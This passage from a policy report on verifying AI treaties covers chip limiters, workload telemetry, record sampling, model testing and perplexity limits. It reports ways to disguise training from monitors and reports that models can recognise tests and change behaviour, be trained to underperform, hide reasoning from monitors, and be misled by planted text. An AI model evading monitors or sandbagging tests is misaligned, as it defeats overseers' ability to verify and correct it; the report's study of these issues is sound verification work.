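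Traffic caps allow an even simpler arrangement. Lucid suggests that each country could build its own limiter and install the two in series. All traffic would pass through both, so the lower cap would apply, and each country would need to trust only its own device. This would not work as well for usage counters, because if the two disagreed, the countries would argue about which was right.

How secure the hardware has to be depends on who is attacking it. Companies trying to avoid the rules would mostly look for software flaws, and existing protections can deal with many of those if manufacturers apply them properly. A government could open and alter chips in a specialized laboratory, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari therefore argues for the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires tampering to leave evidence that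 is detectable later. A government that compromises the design or the factory is more dangerous, because it can affect a whole production run and seals don't protect against this.

### The danger of a remote off-switch

A system that can switch off a violator's chips could also be used against a country that has broken no rule. Whoever issues the licenses could withhold them in a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing key might be able to do much the same. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving exporters that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, cannot shut down a member's reactors remotely. Within a country, a government or a dominant company could use control over computing to suppress critics or competitors.

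One proposed safeguard requires several governments to approve either renewing chip licenses or switching chips off. Requiring unanimity for renewals lets any one government shut down the others' chips by refusing, while requiring it for shutoffs lets a violator block its own punishment. A majority vote avoids both problems but exposes each country to a hostile coalition. Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative, and nobody has settled what should happen when a government doesn't answer.

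Baker and colleagues offer an alternative in which the prover issues its own licenses. A small, known set of the prover's chips would approve every license request. The verifier would monitor all communication with these chips but could not refuse any requests. A secret data center would therefore have to request licenses where the verifier could see it. The prover would keep backup licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first set.

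Signed reports and tamper-evident cases are enough to show what happened at a declared site, so verification doesn't require an off-switch. The guarantee-processor design includes a circuit that destroys a chip after tampering, but that circuit has no remote trigger. A fixed traffic cap doesn't need remote control either, so a foreign government would have to get into the building to misuse it.

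## What does it take to tell training from other chip use?

A treaty could let countries keep using their existing AI models but forbid them to train new ones. Each side would promise that the chips at certain sites will only run existing models. This is a workload-analysis obligation, so counting the chips isn't enough to check it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI chips, found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing unrelated work such as climate modeling.

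Researchers have since made progress with two approaches. One is to measure the physical effects of computing, such as power draw, to infer what kind of job is running. The other is to have the operator commit to records of its work, and then re-run a random sample of the recorded jobs. Both need machine-learning specialists but no frontier model, because a small statistical program can interpret the physical readings, and a re-run only has to produce the same numbers as the original.

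### How training looks from outside

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and therefore roughly three times as much energy for the same text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Each training step ends by updating the model's parameters. This depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. In a large cluster, the chips pause about once a second to exchange gradients, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

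To tell training from other chip use, specialists have to look for patterns over time, and they need examples of many kinds of lawful work to compare with training. A rule based on one measurement would not work. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 inference setups, chosen as difficult cases, and found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training.

### Nine readings, once a second

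Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent each way between the chip and its host computer. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The readings reveal nothing about the content of a model, its data or its code, which should make them easier for companies to accept.

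The classifier was a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings, then votes for or against training. The classifier was right about 98.2% of 30-second samples. It recognized 98.9% of training samples and mislabeled 3.06% of the others as training. On undisguised work, it was more than 99% accurate even for a GPU model from which it had no examples.

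The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training as other chip use and improving the classifier in response. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. It did worse on new disguises, catching between 43% and 87% of cases for the hardest ones, which the researchers designed with full knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. A verifier would therefore want to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

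Disguised training was much easier to catch when it ran on several GPUs at once, with detection at 99.6% or better even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging for a treaty because large-scale training always uses many chips. But the largest test used eight GPUs, and nobody knows whether the result holds for a cluster of thousands, whose operator would have more ways to arrange the work.

### From an error rate to a number of inspections

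At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, 10,000 lawful jobs would produce about 306 alarms. If ten more jobs were secret training runs and the classifier caught all of them, inspectors would have 316 alarms to investigate, and only about 3% would point to secret training. Inspectors could use these alarms to decide where to look next, but a government could hardly accuse a rival based on a single alarm.

This calculation treats each job as a single test, but Rahman and Tajdari measured the error rate on 30-second stretches. A one-hour job contains 120 of those. If the errors were independent and one flagged stretch were enough for an alarm, about 98% of lawful one-hour jobs would set one off. If inspectors waited until most of a job's stretches were flagged, they would get far fewer false alarms, but still some, because a lawful job that resembles training for 30 seconds may well resemble it for the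 whole hour. A verifier would have to measure the error rate for whole jobs under the rule it adopted.

All these results assume that nobody can falsify the readings, so the method needs the tamper-resistant hardware described in the previous section. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a fallback for when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy, using timing and memory tests that indicate how heavily a chip is being used.

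### Sensors that belong to the inspector

Inspectors could also bring their own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and a random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They also tested four disguises, each time excluding that disguise from the classifier's training data. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of them and 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the parameter update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

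The newest result, published on November 24, is a detector built without any examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that an H200 draws during permitted work, including idle periods, then used a simple statistical model to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

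The chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It served a model for only 29 minutes, which is too short to rule out a false-alarm rate of about six an hour during real work. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors at a 100,000-chip site with a probe on every chip would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test also used a single chip and a tiny model, with 168 million parameters.

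An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The monitor raised alarms almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so never changed a model. It therefore suits a treaty that requires operators to declare everything they run, because any undeclared activity is then a reason to investigate.

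The monitor's reliability depends on the original recording. If inspectors leave out a permitted job, the monitor raises constant alarms whenever that job runs, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss training with no sign that it is failing. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control how the recording is made, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

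A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm of a training run in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight ways to disguise the rhythm defeated the method, concealing training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing.

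These figures are promising because an operator needs many more chips if it has to double or triple its computing, and a larger number of chips is easier to find. But no one has tested the method on a real data center. It also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so any other job with a similar cycle would set it off.

### Records that the operator cannot change later

Physical readings can suggest that a job was training, but they can't show which model it trained or on what data. For that, inspectors need records, and they need to know that the operator didn't write them after the fact. Cryptographers solve this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. By handing over hashes today, an operator commits itself to its records without revealing them.

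Shavit proposed that an AI chip's firmware save a copy of the part of the model in its memory at random moments and store a hash of it. The operator would keep a full history of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask for the history behind each stored hash. To test a history, they would pick two neighboring versions of the model, repeat the training between them on a cluster that both sides trust, and check that they got approximately the same result. They would repeat only short segments, because re-running everything would take as much computing as the original.

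Shavit estimated that inspecting 60 chips a year at an owner with 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching, within a month of its end, a training run well above 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For a threshold of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to inspect about 3,000 chips a year. But Shavit's plan needed firmware that many existing chips could not support. Nobody had a proven way to detect a forged training history, and Baker and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2025.

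The 2026 designs move the recording from the chip to the network cable, so they can work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap that would sit where data enters and leaves a data center and hash all the traffic. The verifier would receive only the hashes. Simple optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, would let each side watch what the other's equipment was sending, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other.

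Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, fits the tap into a complete procedure:

1. **Capture.** The taps hash all traffic continuously, and both governments store the hashes.
2. **Storage.** The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and a log of which jobs it belongs to.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
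4. **Disclosure.** The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data center. These computers have no outside connection except a tightly controlled one for challenges and verdicts. Each side has its own machines there, and they check that the data matches the hashes.
5. **Re-run.** The machines repeat the claimed job and compare the results.
6. **Verdict.** If the machines agree, they release a short answer and nothing else.

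Rerunning recorded requests is a suitable way to check a promise to run only existing models. The treaty would list the hashes of the permitted models. Inspectors would run a recorded request through the permitted model that the operator claims to have used and check whether the output matches the recorded answer. They would confirm inference directly instead of searching for signs of training.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. Taps at the edge of a data center can't reveal a job whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop results from leaving unrecorded, and rely on other checks, such as compute accounting, to catch the hidden work itself. Inspectors would also have to guard and search the building to ensure that the operator has no secret radio or cable link to the outside.

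### Why a small sample is enough

Inspectors can sample records in the same way as they sample servers. If a share *p* of an operator's records is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The number of checks inspectors need barely depends on the total number of records, so a site that runs a billion jobs needs about as many as one that runs a million.

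An operator that keeps cheating risks being caught with each round of checks. If only 0.1% of its records are false, 300 checks a month will probably miss them in any given month, but have a 97% chance of catching the operator within a year.

The formula also applies to the 100,000-chip site discussed earlier, which performs about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The table assumes that inspectors sample in proportion to computing time and that a hidden training run is recorded as something other than training.

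| Hidden training in one year | Share of the site's computing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | 36 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | about 370 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | about 3,700 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.008% | about 37,000 |

Compute accounting with a 3% error could not rule out even the 10^25 FLOP run at this site. Inspectors could rule it out by sampling, with about one check a day. Ruling out a 10^24 FLOP run would take about ten checks a day, which an automated system could manage.

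The arithmetic works only if the operator commits to its records before it learns which ones inspectors will choose, if the records cover all the work, and if a false record always fails its check. Honest records must also pass. Suppose a software bug or a faulty chip makes one in 10,000 honest records fail its check. In a year of 3,700 checks, an innocent operator would have a 31% chance of at least one failure. Cankaya's system overview states that the two sides need an agreed procedure for establishing whether a mismatch was accidental, but leaves the details open. In the online discussion below it, a reader objected that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them.

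### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order often depends on how many requests a chip is handling at once, which changes constantly on a busy server. Inspectors who re-run a request may therefore get a slightly different result even if the operator was honest. They can use statistical tests to allow for small differences, and according to *DiFR*, such tests will probably remain necessary where operators use many kinds of chips and software.

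Tolerating differences leaves an operator some room to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 GPUs could use it to smuggle out about 40 million bits a second in ordinary-looking answers. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inspectors can often reproduce inference bit for bit. The operator has to log the right details, such as how many requests the chip processed together, and avoid a few operations whose order is unpredictable. Inspectors don't need the same model of chip, since software can imitate how another Nvidia chip rounds numbers. Cankaya has not yet optimized this proof-of-concept software, so it may be slow for large models.

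Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, because each step starts from the result of the one before and involves many more chips exchanging much more data. In the discussion below the overview, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. A treaty that allowed only inference at certain sites could therefore be easier to verify than one that allowed training up to a limit.

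### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The methods described so far assume that training and inference are different jobs. Reinforcement learning combines them, because the developer runs inference to produce the model's attempts at a task, then trains the model on the scored attempts.

Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If a developer generates 100 attempts of equal length and trains on the best ten, 77% of the operations are inference. The share of chip time is probably higher still, because generating text depends on memory speed and uses the chip's arithmetic less efficiently. A perfect classifier would correctly label most of the chip time as inference, even though the developer is generating the text to train a model.

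Developers can also generate the attempts on one group of chips and update the model on another. Inspectors watching the first group would see only inference, even though all of its work served to train a model. If those chips ran a permitted model, their use would even comply with the promise to "only run existing models". As with synthetic data, this work differs from ordinary inference in what happens to the answers afterward.

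Re-running samples should help if the developer keeps sending updated versions of the model back to the chips that make the attempts. Those chips would no longer be running a model on the permitted list, and an exact re-run with the permitted version would produce slightly different numbers. The text might still come out the same, so the operator would have to commit to some of the intermediate numbers too. If the original model made all the attempts, however, every re-run would match. Inspectors would then have to trace where the data went, but an honest company might also store millions of answers for reasons unrelated to training, such as testing a product.

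Reinforcement learning also weakens a safeguard in Shavit's plan. An operator could commit to its training data before a run begins, which would make the training history harder to forge. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the data during the run, so the operator cannot commit to it in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way around this. Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in the ordinary training they describe, and neither do Gargiulo and Kulp, so the accuracy figures from their experiments may not apply to it.

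A treaty could count the attempts as training, as the European Commission does with synthetic data. This would close the gap in the treaty's text, but inspectors would have to establish the purpose of a lot of inference that looks ordinary. Only a limit on all computing at a site would avoid that task, and it has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Where specialist checks stop being enough

Checking whether a job matches its declaration gives a definite answer, but it takes specialist engineers, who have to rebuild the operator's software, repeat the calculation and explain any differences. Checking whether a model is on a permitted list is simpler, because a program only has to compare two hashes.

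It is much harder to judge whether an unfamiliar program is allowed. An operator might submit new code and describe it as a weather simulation or a safety experiment. Re-running it would prove that the code produced the recorded output, but someone would still have to work out what the code was for. Human specialists could do this for a few programs, but Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. The overview proposes AI "inspector agents" for cases that need judgment, such as deciding whether a model's answers show a forbidden use.

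Such a reviewer might have to be a capable AI model, and the two sides would again have to agree on whose AI to trust. The model could raise many false alarms, and an operator could plant text in its files to mislead the model. It is less clear that such a model is needed just to identify the type of job running. In a demonstration that the overview describes, Hausenloy and Li had a version of Anthropic's Claude use power, temperature and similar data to decide whether a chip was training or doing inference. Rahman and Tajdari's random forest does the same task without a language model.

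A treaty could avoid much of the judgment involved in telling training from other uses by allowing only approved programs on monitored chips. Specialists from both sides would review each program once, and after that, comparing hashes would be enough to confirm that a chip is running an approved program. This might work well at sites that serve finished models to customers, where the software changes fairly slowly. But researchers change their code many times a day, and they would have to wait for a foreign government's approval each time.

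## Which obligations cannot be settled by watching the hardware?

Inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that a chip is running a model from an approved list, but someone first has to decide which models belong on the list, and no chip reading can settle that. The same problem affects a promise to build no model above a stated capability, to release no model before it passes a safety test, or to build no model more than a set distance beyond human ability. All of these are model-judgment obligations. A ban on researching certain methods is also hard to check from the hardware, in this case because most of the evidence is in people's heads and files.

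To check an obligation that depends on testing a model, inspectors have to run the test, decide whether to believe the result, and confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. Hardware monitoring can settle only whether the two models match.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Inspectors could hash the model file before the test. They could then re-run some recorded requests, as they would for a list of permitted models, to confirm that the operator is serving the model that was tested. The dates of the records would show whether the model was in service before it passed. So inspectors can check whether testing came before release without judging the model.

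Having each chip attest to the model it is running would be simpler, but Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that this is difficult because so much AI hardware and software is proprietary. The closest precedent is the digital locks that publishers put on music and films, which Scher notes have a poor track record.

A match also covers only the model's parameters. After the test, the developer could connect the same file to scaffolding, such as a search engine, programming tools, or a program that divides long tasks into steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing what AI can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A treaty would therefore have to require tests of the whole product, repeated whenever the tools change.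 If the developer publishes the model file, anyone can train it further, and inspectors will never see most of the resulting versions.

### Running the test

Running a test is mostly routine. A program inside a sealed computer system gives the model a fixed set of questions and records the answers. The developer should hand over the model's hash before anyone reveals the questions. Otherwise the developer could train the model to fail those specific questions.

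One rule Scher suggests would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Recording the score is easy, and so is estimating the share of code with a program once inspectors have the real training data.

But a test can check a ceiling only if it contains tasks that hard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them partly by the length of the tasks they can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a treaty set its ceiling at 40 hours, testers would have to write and calibrate longer tasks before they could enforce that limit.

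### Believing the result

A high test score is good evidence that a model has an ability, because difficult problems are hard to solve by accident, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. Scher writes that putting an upper bound on what a model can do is not currently feasible, and that test scores can only indicate a need for further investigation.

A model may score low because the testers used poor prompts or gave it too few tools. It may also recognize the test and behave differently. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. The article summarizes *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. The experts disagreed about whether "honeypots",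 staged situations meant to tempt a model into misbehaving, provide any meaningful evidence.

Sampling can be less reliable for checking a model's behavior than for checking servers and records. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 0.1% of conversations. Testers who hold 3,000 conversations with it have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once (1 − 0.999^3000), assuming the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A server's serial number stays the same during an inspection, but a model that can recognize a test may behave differently. In that case, 3,000 conversations without the forbidden behavior may only show how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

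A government that wants to keep a dangerous model could also train it to perform badly on certain subjects. Testers counter this with elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability. They vary the prompts, add tools, allow more time, and may train the model briefly on examples of the task done well. Training is the strongest of these methods, but it requires access to the parameters, experience with similar models, and good examples. People can write examples for tasks they know how to do. For tasks at the edge of human skill, testers may need another strong AI model to produce the examples or grade the attempts, and the two governments would have to agree on which model to use. An ordinary program can check the answers to some tasks, such as computer-checked mathematical proofs, which avoids this problem. Successful elicitation also leaves the testers with a more dangerous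 model than the one they received, which is another reason to do it in a sealed system.

Reviewers of AI companies already have to take a lot on trust. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the evidence included internal test suites and monitoring that outsiders could not see. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such trust can work between an American company and an American nonprofit, but Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to accept Anthropic's internal tests as proof, and American inspectors would be just as wary of a Chinese company's.

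### A set distance beyond human ability

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

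A verifier needs a scale of ability with a human level marked on it to check such a limit. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the units on existing scales mean very little. Chess-style ratings can predict how often one player will outscore another, but not how much more able the winner is. Indexes that combine many tests resemble IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not equal the gap between 115 and 130. Two governments could agree on a maximum score, but they couldn't measure "20% smarter than people". The human level would also change if people became more capable, so someone would have to keep measuring people as well as models.

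Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so companies should compare how well their models do it. Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until people could better understand and monitor AI.

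### How perplexity works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower scores are better. For a passage of two tokens:

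- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.8.
- Model B gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Its log-perplexity is 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be around 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

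These small changes have recently come much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Perplexity falls between the classes in this report's sorting test. The calculation is simple, and a fixed program can do it without judging whether an answer is clever or dangerous. But inspectors need access to the model, which makes the check far more intrusive than reading a power meter. They also need text that the model has never seen, since a model that has memorized the test would score better than it should. OpenAI used its own unpublished code, which a rival could not trust or expect to receive.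 For a treaty, each government could write half of the text and reveal it only inside a sealed system, after the developer had committed to the model.

The score also describes the model after pretraining, while customers use a version that has been trained further. Inspectors would have to use workload analysis to confirm that this version came from the pretrained model, drawing on the training records and partial re-runs described in the previous section.

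### Objections to a perplexity limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but gave three objections to basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarizes the objections.

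Kaplan first objects that perplexity misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on ability, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

OpenAI's own graph supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate the models. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. However, the post adds that OpenAI's test text was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is partly a measurement artifact.

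Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining, and proposed using it alongside other measurements. A limit could also slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity improve 52% as fast as the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that evidence, a perplexity limit could cut the speed of progress by about half at most. The effect might well be smaller, because these developers were not working under a limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else.

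The second objection is that a developer can easily make its score worse without weakening the model. Unlike with most tests, the developer wants to do badly on this one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it.

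Overconfidence has a similar effect. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that perplexity does not always favor the more accurate of two models, because a more confident model scores better only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 60% confident. Its log-perplexity is 0.67. A second model answers 80% correctly but is always 99% confident, and its log-perplexity is 0.93, which is worse. An auditor who thought to lower the second model's confidence to 80% would get 0.50 and see that it was the better model.

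That trick is easy to undo, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. Competent auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover what the developer had hidden. What counts as cheating might also be unclear if a company trained its models to do something other than predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party decides disputes. They think auditors would notice flagrant cheating and could improve the standard over time.

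Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons of log-perplexity even when nobody cheats. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a limit. A model that treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25 has a log-perplexity of 1.39 on that word. A model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5 makes the word equally likely, but its log-perplexity is 0.69. A treaty could fix this by measuring log-perplexity per character instead of per token.

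Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Safety is another argument for the limit. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Developers monitor written reasoning for signs of trouble, so lower perplexity makes models harder to oversee. A limit would slow this change, even if companies kept making their models more capable in other ways.

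Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but rivals would find them much harder to agree on. To measure evasion, for example, testers have to find the model's best attempt, which raises all the problems of elicitation again.

### Bans on research

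A treaty might ban research as well as large training runs, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher's paper examines how governments could check such a ban under MIRI's draft treaty, but leaves open which research would be illegal.

Watching chips helps less here because early experiments can be small. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett that found developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s are half of MIRI's cutoff for unmonitored chips, and could perform 10^21 FLOP in less than four days at 40% utilization. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually want more chips and become easier to detect.

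Scher lists 28 mechanisms, most of which rely on people, documents and intelligence:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations doing high-risk work | 12 | Resident auditors, research plans filed in advance, signed statements from employees, code review |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training methods, training data and the content of inference |
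| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Better security for models, algorithms and data |

Several methods for checking these obligations have long precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and allows short-notice inspections that a country cannot refuse, although no country has requested one. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown they are reliable for screening.

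The number of people to watch may be manageable. Estimates of how many researchers are relevant range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is included, and Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. If the research became a crime, Scher expects effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

Inspectors would still need to know what counts as forbidden research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which computing improves AI capabilities. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves room for safety research, but accept that it will misclassify some work and would rather restrict harmless projects than miss harmful ones. Negotiators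 who wanted to ban particular methods would face the same choice, and a company could describe almost any experiment as safety research.

A research ban is therefore hard to check with hardware, but much of the checking doesn't require frontier AI. A whistleblower or a seized notebook can expose a secret project, and specialists can read the code. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects, but favors automated review for declared organizations, covering code and what people ask AI models to do. Such a system could protect privacy and security by default and call in human reviewers only when needed, but the two sides would again have to agree on whose AI to trust.

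Verification methods that depend on people will also weaken as AI takes over more of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty enters into force. A secret project might then need chips and a capable model but few or no researchers who could talk to an inspector.

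## Do limits on compute keep limiting what AI can do?

Governments worry about what AI can do, and a compute limit might not keep restricting that even if inspectors counted every chip correctly. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so the models allowed under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP keep improving. This is the main objection to measurement-only obligations, and its strength depends on how fast the compute requirement falls.

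### How fast the compute requirement falls

MIRI's draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year.

For the newer estimate, the researchers placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that ability depends on compute like this:

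ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + q

Here *q* is the quality of the algorithms and data, and *k* is how much a developer gains from extra compute. Comparisons of different-sized models trained with the same recipe, in three generations of Meta's Llama family, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *q* rose by about 0.297 a year. After a year, a developer could therefore reach the same ability with about a sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

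The result depends heavily on the value of *k*, which comes from only twelve models. Two of the Llama generations imply that the requirement falls fourfold or fivefold a year, but the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no fall, to 50. Their central estimate was ninefold when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

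On the same scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms and data would have supplied about 0.3 points of that with no increase in training compute, so a freeze on training compute would have removed a little under half of the progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms, in which case a freeze would remove even less.

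### What a fixed limit would allow

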